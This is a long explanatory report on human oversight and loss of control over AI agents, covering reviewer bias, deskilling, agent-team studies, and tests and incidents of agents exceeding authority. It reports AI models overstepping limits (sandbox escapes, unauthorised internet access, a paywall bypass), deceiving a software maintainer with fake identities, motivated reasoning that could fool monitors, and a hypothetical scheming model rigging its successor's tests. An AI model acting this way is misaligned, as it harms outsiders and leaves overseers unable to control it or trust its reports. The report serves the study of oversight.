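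Choosing more carefully which changes people read would help. If an automatic filter put 3 of the 4 harmful changes among the reviewer's 160, only 1.6 would get through, nearly as good a result as having ten reviewers. Alternatively, software could do all the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A check that did equally well on all 2,000 changes would let through only 0.4 harmful changes a day. By this measure, a company could become safer by replacing human approval with an automated check. But harmful code changes can be much subtler than the clearly dangerous commands in that test, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company would also have to notice if the check stopped working, which is the problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.

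### Whether people lose the skill to take over

Lost skill takes longer to recover from than careless reading, because a reviewer who no longer knows how to do the work cannot take over at short notice. The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The date of the appointment then determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

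*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had over 27 years of experience on average.

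The comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, though Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The doctors were also busier. Including those done with AI, examinations in the sample rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

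If the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for doctors to lose a skill they had used for decades. They may instead have got used to waiting for a marker to appear. The difference matters to an employer because people can drop a habit faster than they can relearn a skill.

A later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%). Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no real change after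 adjustment for differences between patients. The result for this group is less certain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that last period.

The Norwegian trial followed each doctor for longer, while the Polish study measured adenomas directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Experienced doctors may therefore lose little from a few months with AI. Bainbridge worried most about people who had gone years without doing the task and people who had never learned to do it unaided, and neither team studied these groups. An organisation can also lose a skill when the people who have it leave, even if none of them has lost it.

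### From individual reviewers to whole organisations

The colonoscopy studies, the emissions experiment and the test with dangerous commands all measured individuals. An organisation may do better than its members because it can rotate staff before they tire, have two people check the same change, or compare payments with bank records. It can also do worse if each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s among bystanders in emergencies.

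*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in teams of AI agents. In the main test, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

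Programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two older models the gap was 5 points or less. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program, and were less likely to test the whole program on real data or to fix a danger they found. Averaged over the five models, the detection rate was 24 points higher for a single agent, and differences in testing and in finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of that advantage.

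Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable remedy was to have both this safety lead and a manager who wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

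The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker in a second task, a program that recommended news articles. There, teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single agents, and differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which may have made the link between behaviour and results look stronger than it was.

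These results apply more directly to companies that use agents to check other agents than to those that use human reviewers. An agent that stays within its assigned task may simply be following instructions, so the results do not show that human reviewers behave the same way. They do suggest testing whether one named person with authority over the whole system prevents more harm than several extra human reviewers who each see part of it.

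### When switching off costs too much

Switching a tool off is easy only if the organisation can manage without it. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for any process that people could stop simply and cheaply. The difficult cases were processes that had to keep going, such as flying an aircraft.

An office tool can gradually become such a case. The telephone company still receives 1,500 claims a day, and its three remaining clerks can handle 150. If it switches the agent off, 1,350 claims a day go unanswered, and after ten working days the backlog is 13,500. Suppose a manager suspects that the agent is wrongly paying 1% of claims at $40 each. Losing $600 a day is a much smaller problem than the backlog would be, so the manager leaves the agent running while someone investigates. That decision is sensible, but the same reasoning still applies when the errors reach 5% and cost $3,000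 a day, and the manager may keep deciding that it is not yet worth switching the agent off.

The off switch therefore protects the company only from faults that would do more damage than the backlog from a shutdown. A shutdown would also disrupt the fraud team and the finance department, because their software depends on the agent to work properly. The company may not discover this until someone tries to switch the agent off. By then it meets the part of the definition of loss of control that covers people who can stop a system only at very high cost, even though the agent has never resisted anyone.

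Keeping the agent easy to switch off costs money every day. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. At the telephone company, the three clerks could work out 150 claims a day themselves before seeing the agent's answers. They would keep their skill, and the company would get an independent measure of how often the agent is wrong. But to switch the agent off for a week, the company would need many more trained people available, and a manager under pressure to cut costs will find it hard to justify paying them. There is much less evidence that organisations reach this stage than there is for routine approval, and the case for it rests mostly on reasoning of this kind.

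### Rules that keep a human in the loop

Lawmakers have often responded to automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used for hiring or assessing credit, but probably not the refund agent or an ordinary coding agent. Those who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. An organisation that builds such a system for its own use has the duties of both the supplier and the user.

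Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match in most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the programmers who knew about security incidents approved more actions without close review, although knowing about incidents is different from knowing about one's own bias.

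*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that such rules rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence suggested that they mostly cannot. Worse, the rules give agencies a false sense of security, so they adopt faulty algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and the nominal overseer takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval.

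Weak oversight is better than none if the company would have run the agent anyway. In the example of the 2,000 changes, the reviewer stops a harmful change about every four days that would otherwise go through. But if the company let the agent make 2,000 changes a day only because a person was "in the loop", having a reviewer led to 3.7 harmful changes a day that would not otherwise have happened. Green's argument is strongest in this second situation and weakest where an organisation has already committed itself to the tool.

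In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its situation, a condition they called tracking. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. They did not think that control requires a person to approve each action.

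At the telephone company, the tracking condition would require the agent to stop paying refunds if a faulty log suddenly showed 30,000 customers due the same refund, because the company's reason for paying would no longer hold. Tracing would require a manager who knows that the agent can make such payments and takes responsibility for them. A clerk who approves refunds without reading them satisfies neither condition. On this view, a signature at the end of the process is a poor way to control an automated system, but the failure of case-by-case approval does not show that people cannot control such systems.

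That answers the most pessimistic reading of the evidence, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions need testing just as much as the human oversight that Green criticised. It is hard to confirm that an agent built on a language model will respond to the right reasons in a new situation. The responsible manager may leave, or may never have understood the tool, particularly if a coding agent wrote it.

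An organisation can do some of that testing itself by putting known faults into its own review queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with the dangerous commands, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 5 out of 50, approval gives the organisation very little protection, and it would do better to narrow what the agent can do than to require another approval.

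## Tests of whether AI agents exceed the authority they are given

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by planting some in the review queue. Measuring the agent is harder because it can exceed its authority for several reasons, and only some of them suggest active loss of control.

### What a test has to show

Suppose the telephone company owes a customer $80. The refund agent must send any refund above $50 to a supervisor, but it pays two refunds of $40 instead. It seems to have got around its limit, but the company should check a few things before concluding that it did.

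To count as exceeding its authority, the agent must have been able to read the rule when it paid. If the rule was in a manual that nobody gave it, the test shows only that the company failed to communicate the rule. The agent must also have had a permitted way to end the task, which can include reporting that it could not complete it. If the supervisor's queue was broken and the company had ordered the agent to pay every claim by Friday, the agent had two conflicting instructions. Finally, the agent must have made the payments. An agent that considers splitting a refund and decides against it has not exceeded its authority.

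An agent can fail in all these ways without undermining anyone's oversight. If it lists both payments openly in its daily summary, the supervisor can see the breach and correct it. Recording them as two separate complaints so that the supervisor won't notice is much closer to active loss of control.

A single test run is weak evidence of whether an AI agent will exceed its authority. Researchers need many runs that differ in only one respect to tell whether the agent was responding to a rule, a deadline or an opportunity to overstep.

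### An experiment with missing limits

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent gave five models ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment, with no attacker and no hidden instructions. They counted a loss of control whenever an agent took an action that its operator had not authorised and that changed something in the environment. This definition is broad, since it includes breaches that people could easily reverse.

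The researchers varied three things: goal pressure, such as an approaching deadline; whether a forbidden action became technically possible late in the task; and whether the agent could still read the limits it had been given. A language model can only take in so much text at once, so during a long task the program running the agent may replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. In half of the runs, the summary kept the goal and the progress so far but left out the prohibitions.

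Two settings for each factor make eight combinations. Each model did each of six tasks five times under every combination, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table combines the runs with and without pressure.

| What the agent could read | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All its limits | No | 0 |
| All its limits | Yes | 28 (9.3%) |
| No prohibitions | No | 0 |
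| No prohibitions | Yes | 165 (55%) |

The test design almost guarantees the 0% results, because an agent cannot take an action that is unavailable to it. The rise from 0% to 55% therefore mostly reflects the opportunity to take the action. The effect of removing the prohibitions is the difference between 9.3% and 55%.

Goal pressure had a much smaller effect. It raised the violation rate from 14.5% to 17.7% across all runs, and from 49% to 61% in the runs in the last row. One of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

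In one of the later tasks, an agent had to plan how to return a company's live software to an earlier version. Its instructions were not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the person in charge of the release if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. The agent changed the live software itself when the summary left out those instructions, but the same model asked the person in charge what to do when the summary kept them.

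This was one of ten further tasks, which Ying and colleagues ran only under pressure, with the prohibitions missing and a forbidden action available. Agents broke their limits in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. In a customer refund task, they sent money without authority in 12 of 25 runs. The researchers then repeated all 250 runs with only the limits restored and found no violations. On four of the tasks with high violation rates, they also tested a summary that kept the prohibitions. Agents committed no violations in 100 runs with this summary, compared with a violation rate of 87% with the summary that left the prohibitions out, so shortening the history did not by itself cause violations.

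#### The violations that count

The 55% and 62% figures are weak evidence of active loss of control, because those agents could no longer read the rule they broke, which makes the violation a mistake in Shah and colleagues' terms. Ying and colleagues also removed the prohibitions on purpose and did not measure how often ordinary summaries lose them, so a company should not expect violations at close to these rates. But Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite incidents outside the laboratory in which agents, after compaction, took destructive actions against their users' explicit instructions.

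The 28 violations by agents that could read all their limits are more troubling. The totals for each task and model imply that all 28 came from one task, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own laboratory's resources, and report that it was blocked if the documented checks failed. When the models could read this rule, three of them went to an outside source in 28 of their 30 runs, while the other two never broke it.

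When those three models could read the rule, they broke it only in the task where following it meant admitting failure. In the other tasks they followed it, which usually meant waiting or asking somebody. One simulated task is not enough to establish a pattern, but a difficult task also contributed to the most serious real incident.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI was measuring the hacking skills of seven models by asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

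In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

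AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. It does this to find out the most a model can do, and the public cannot use the models in that form. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that the safeguards were off, and reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

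The incident meets only some of the conditions for a good test. The agent took actions that affected real people, but nobody had specifically told it not to deceive outsiders or explained how it could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. In other runs, it had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the challenge.

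The agent aimed its deception at the project's maintainer and other outsiders, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI did not lose control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

#### What the replays found

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas" who were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays of the incident, run at AISI to test whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers summarised the agent's work up to just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, while another program made up the responses so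 that nothing reached the internet. In separate replays, they asked the model about the maintainer.

When the researchers added about four details and questioned Mythos 5, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 details. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

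Those three runs come closest to a proper test of active loss of control, because the limit was explicit and the agent could read it. With only 25 runs in total, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The other 22 runs are encouraging because a plain prohibition usually worked, whereas a great deal of evidence about the maintainer had not. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that organisations normally put such limits in an agent's main instructions, not in a summary of its work.

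Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured whatever conclusion would let it carry on. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training put too much weight on finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

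This kind of reasoning makes an agent harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may find a plausible excuse instead of an admission.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. That result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

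#### How newer models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasoning of models that did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
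| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse, as OpenAI's later models did.

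Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but they also became better at recognising tests. The possibility of being in a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the reasoning of newer Claude models. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data cannot settle the question.

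Anthropic's later work has not settled this question either. For Mythos 5.2, the company examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The good scores are still informative if awareness makes the model only slightly more careful, but if it accounts for most of the good behaviour, they are a poor guide to how the model will act when it does not detect a test.

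### How strong the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of earlier models. The studies covered eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. Overall, they judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible".

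Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If the telephone company's agent gives a supervisor a false figure, it may be deceiving the supervisor or may have misread the log. Content validity is whether the test covers all of the property it is meant to measure. A test that looks only for false statements would miss an agent that tells the truth but deletes a record. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test, for example with real customers and real money.

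If a study is rated clearly inadequate on any of the three criteria, its evidence is "speculative". If the ratings are mostly cautious, the evidence is "weak", and if they are mostly good, it is "high". The study's findings then determine whether the risk is labelled "plausible" or "implausible". A badly designed experiment could therefore count as speculative even if 90% of its agents deceived their users, and a very good one could count as highly plausible even if the genuine deception it found was rare. "Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious flaws, not that the risk is unlikely.

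No study was good enough to support a stronger positive label for any property. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, so Uuk and colleagues called that evidence speculative. They judged situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results because null results attract less attention.

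External validity was the most widespread weakness, and none of the 19 studies rated highly on it. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let an agent attack real people as a test. AISI did so by accident, so its incident has the realism the studies lacked, but its faulty prompts and missing instructions make the behaviour harder to interpret. The replays fixed some of those problems by returning to a simulation.

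The review covers models up to mid-2025. It considers only active loss of control, by systems that seek power, and leaves out passive loss of control. Its finding on situational awareness already looks dated, at least on whether models can recognise a test.

Later systems have also made parts of the February 2026 international report by Bengio and colleagues out of date. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and considered long autonomous operation not yet feasible. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AISI described Mythos 5's actions as sustained activity, and said its goal-directed deception had been largely theoretical until recently. These changes remove one reason for thinking loss of control was still far off, but they do not show that an agent could keep going once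 people tried to stop it. The report's warning that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use has held up well.

After the incidents of the summer, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

#### Whether tests predict anything

Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four safety tests and found no sign that the tests ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what chance would produce. If the tests measured a general tendency to misbehave, their rankings should have been similar. The tests covered different risks, such as harmful requests and hidden instructions, so a model could resist one well and another badly. A company that chooses the "safest" model from a single ranking may therefore learn very little about the risk it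 faces.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, had more success by combining tests. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, ability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a model near zero on any of them gets a low combined score. The combined score correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models completed a harmful task undetected in longer simulations. But this shows only that simple tests can predict the results of more elaborate ones. Nobody has yet shown that either kind predicts how often agents exceed their authority at work.

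### The sceptical reading

These results may be accurate and still reveal little about ordinary agents, because researchers often design situations to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic (2026), for instance, describes its simulations from that summer as a record of what it found when it "actively" looked for misalignment. Such experiments can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

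This is a good reason not to treat 55% or 60% as a forecast. It applies less well to the July incident, because AISI was testing hacking skills and did not expect the agent to deceive anyone. At least one case has also occurred outside any test. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer to make them reconsider rejecting its code. Such cases may well be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found only four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, although in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to do anything similar.

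Role-play is a harder problem. People and networks in a hacking challenge are usually invented, so a model might reasonably treat everyone it meets as fictional. In 89% of the simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the responses it received were fabricated. Its score of 32% is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat real people, even though the attacks were outside its task.

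The same excuse is weaker for Mythos 5. In the replays it kept attacking after the summary said that the maintainer was real, and it acknowledged the harm when the researchers asked. In its reasoning during the later simulations, it described the services it was using as real more often than as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This is less convincing when the model is correct, but it seems right when the model has poor grounds for saying so, because an agent that adopts a convenient belief during a test could do the same in real use.

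Too much access explains how these agents were able to act, but not why some models took unsanctioned action and others didn't. AISI left the internet open, Amazon's engineers let Kiro work with their own permissions, and Anthropic's four incidents began when a configuration error connected test systems to the internet. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models, which made 44 of the 122 runs, took none. Some of the five may simply have been less capable, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also had the opportunity in the later simulations and hardly ever took it.

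The sceptic has a stronger case about the remedy. Narrower permissions work against violations caused by a lost instruction, a false belief or a disregard for the rules, so they help even if a company never learns which was the cause. For example, if the refund agent's credential only allows payments to accounts that customers have already registered, the agent cannot send money to any other account.

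## AI companies that run on their own models

Narrowing an agent's permissions is hardest for the companies that train the models, because the most valuable job they can give a model is helping to build the next one, which requires wide access. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them.

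AI developers are also the clearest example of organisations that rely on tools they built. Their staff may work with a less restricted version of a model than customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Some employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions, and the model may be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

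### How much of the work the models do

In 2024 Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, according to Stix and colleagues. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that AI had generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Kwon and Casper. He has also said that Claude, the company's model, plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

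Knowing whether a company's research goes faster is more useful than knowing the share of its code written by AI, because that share does not show who is in charge of the work. An engineer who asks AI for ten versions of a program and accepts one has made the important decision, yet the company would count the whole program as AI-written.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which on a simple reading means Anthropic would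 have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

The measured speedup is much smaller than the tenfold gain a company might see if research consisted only of writing code and its models wrote 90% of it. This suggests that other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run, now takes up most of the time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated AI researcher".

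### Faults that models pass to their successors

Stix and colleagues describe two dangers of internal deployment without proper rules. The first is loss of control to a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. A company that does not know its model is scheming might use it to automate AI research, or even to replace safety researchers. The model would then gain computing power and access through its ordinary work.

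Suppose a model has learned to finish tasks by any means and to hide how it did so. Staff ask it to choose training examples for its successor and to write the tests the successor must pass. It picks examples that reward the same habit and writes tests that do not reveal it. The successor passes, then does the same job for the next model. By the third generation, models with the fault have produced the training data, the tests and the software that reports the results. Staff could still shut the project down, but every result they see looks good.

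A fault could spread from one model to the next without any scheming. A model that does not recognise a certain kind of mistake will probably write tests that miss it, and a successor developed with those tests may also fail to recognise it. Staff can interrupt the spread of a fault, whether or not it is deliberate, by writing some of the tests themselves or using a model from another company, if they still have the time and skill.

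### A company that gains power unseen

The second danger arises from automating AI research. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and their cost gives it a reason to automate their work. The first company to do so can improve its models faster, use them to automate more of the work, and pull further ahead. It then has a reason to keep its best models for itself instead of selling them. In the extreme case, which Stix and colleagues call an internal "intelligence explosion", outsiders would see only older products while the company gained enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning, as could an AI-enabled coup.

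A company that withheld all its best models would lose the income that pays for its computers, so it seems unlikely to leave the market completely. Keeping the strongest model in-house for a while is easier, and it already happens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, available to only some of the company's staff, that had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

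The evidence for the steps in these scenarios varies a great deal.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models write most of a developer's code | Observed at Anthropic, by its chief executive's account |
| Models speed up AI research | Measured at Anthropic, with a wide range of uncertainty |
| Models do the most important research unaided | Not yet, according to METR |
| Models overstep their limits during in-house work | Observed at OpenAI and Anthropic |
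| A scheming model passes its faults to a successor | Projected |
| A company gains decisive power unseen | Projected |

The lack of known cases in the last two rows is less reassuring than usual, because in both scenarios the people who would report the problem cannot see it. This also makes the scenarios hard to disprove. A company could make the first scenario easier to test by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether staff find it in the successor.

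### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI had trained its internal model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal messaging system, although the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them publicly. The model got out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen and used the method. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the company could not take the information back.

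OpenAI paused staff access to the model. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks. Ying and colleagues found a similar problem when summaries dropped an agent's prohibitions. OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable even when the result was not. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company restored limited access.

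A more serious incident followed in July. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved. Staff began to treat the event as a security incident on 5 July, a day after an internal service the agents had been using became unstable and stopped. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

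In August, OpenAI began a two-week pause on some training of models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers.

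Anthropic had similar trouble, including the four cases of unauthorised access it found in its transcripts. Bot Mutiny reports another case, confirmed by Anthropic, in which Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the American state of Georgia during an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic said Claude did not reach any individual voter's records. Because this happened during ordinary office work, it weakens the argument that agents overstep only when researchers give them hacking challenges.

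None of these events was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because staff regained control without extreme cost. Neither company has described any of them as a model's attempt to shape its successor. But the events do show that models had the opportunity to do damage inside the companies that developed them, and sometimes did.

### What OpenAI changed

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞.

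| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

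Research models now train without an internet connection, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape their isolated environment. The precautions are strict partly because research models have not finished their safety training, and partly because OpenAI runs agents at large scale. It had 10,000 of them work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

The risk changes most at the second stage, when a model has passed its review and staff can use it with access to the internet and to OpenAI's messages, source code and infrastructure. Before giving this access, OpenAI tests whether the model tends to evade restrictions, replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves, and checks how easily people can monitor it. A separate automatic reviewer normally examines risky actions by coding agents, and OpenAI monitors everything the model does.

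OpenAI says that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm, but it relies more on alignment once the model has access to the company's own systems. This is defensible because the model has had more training by then and monitoring continues. However, this reliance makes the review very important, and a model's awareness of being tested could distort the review's results.

#### The 35-second halt

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping research models; Knight Capital had nothing comparable in 2012. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system operates at the level of the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a particular program. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

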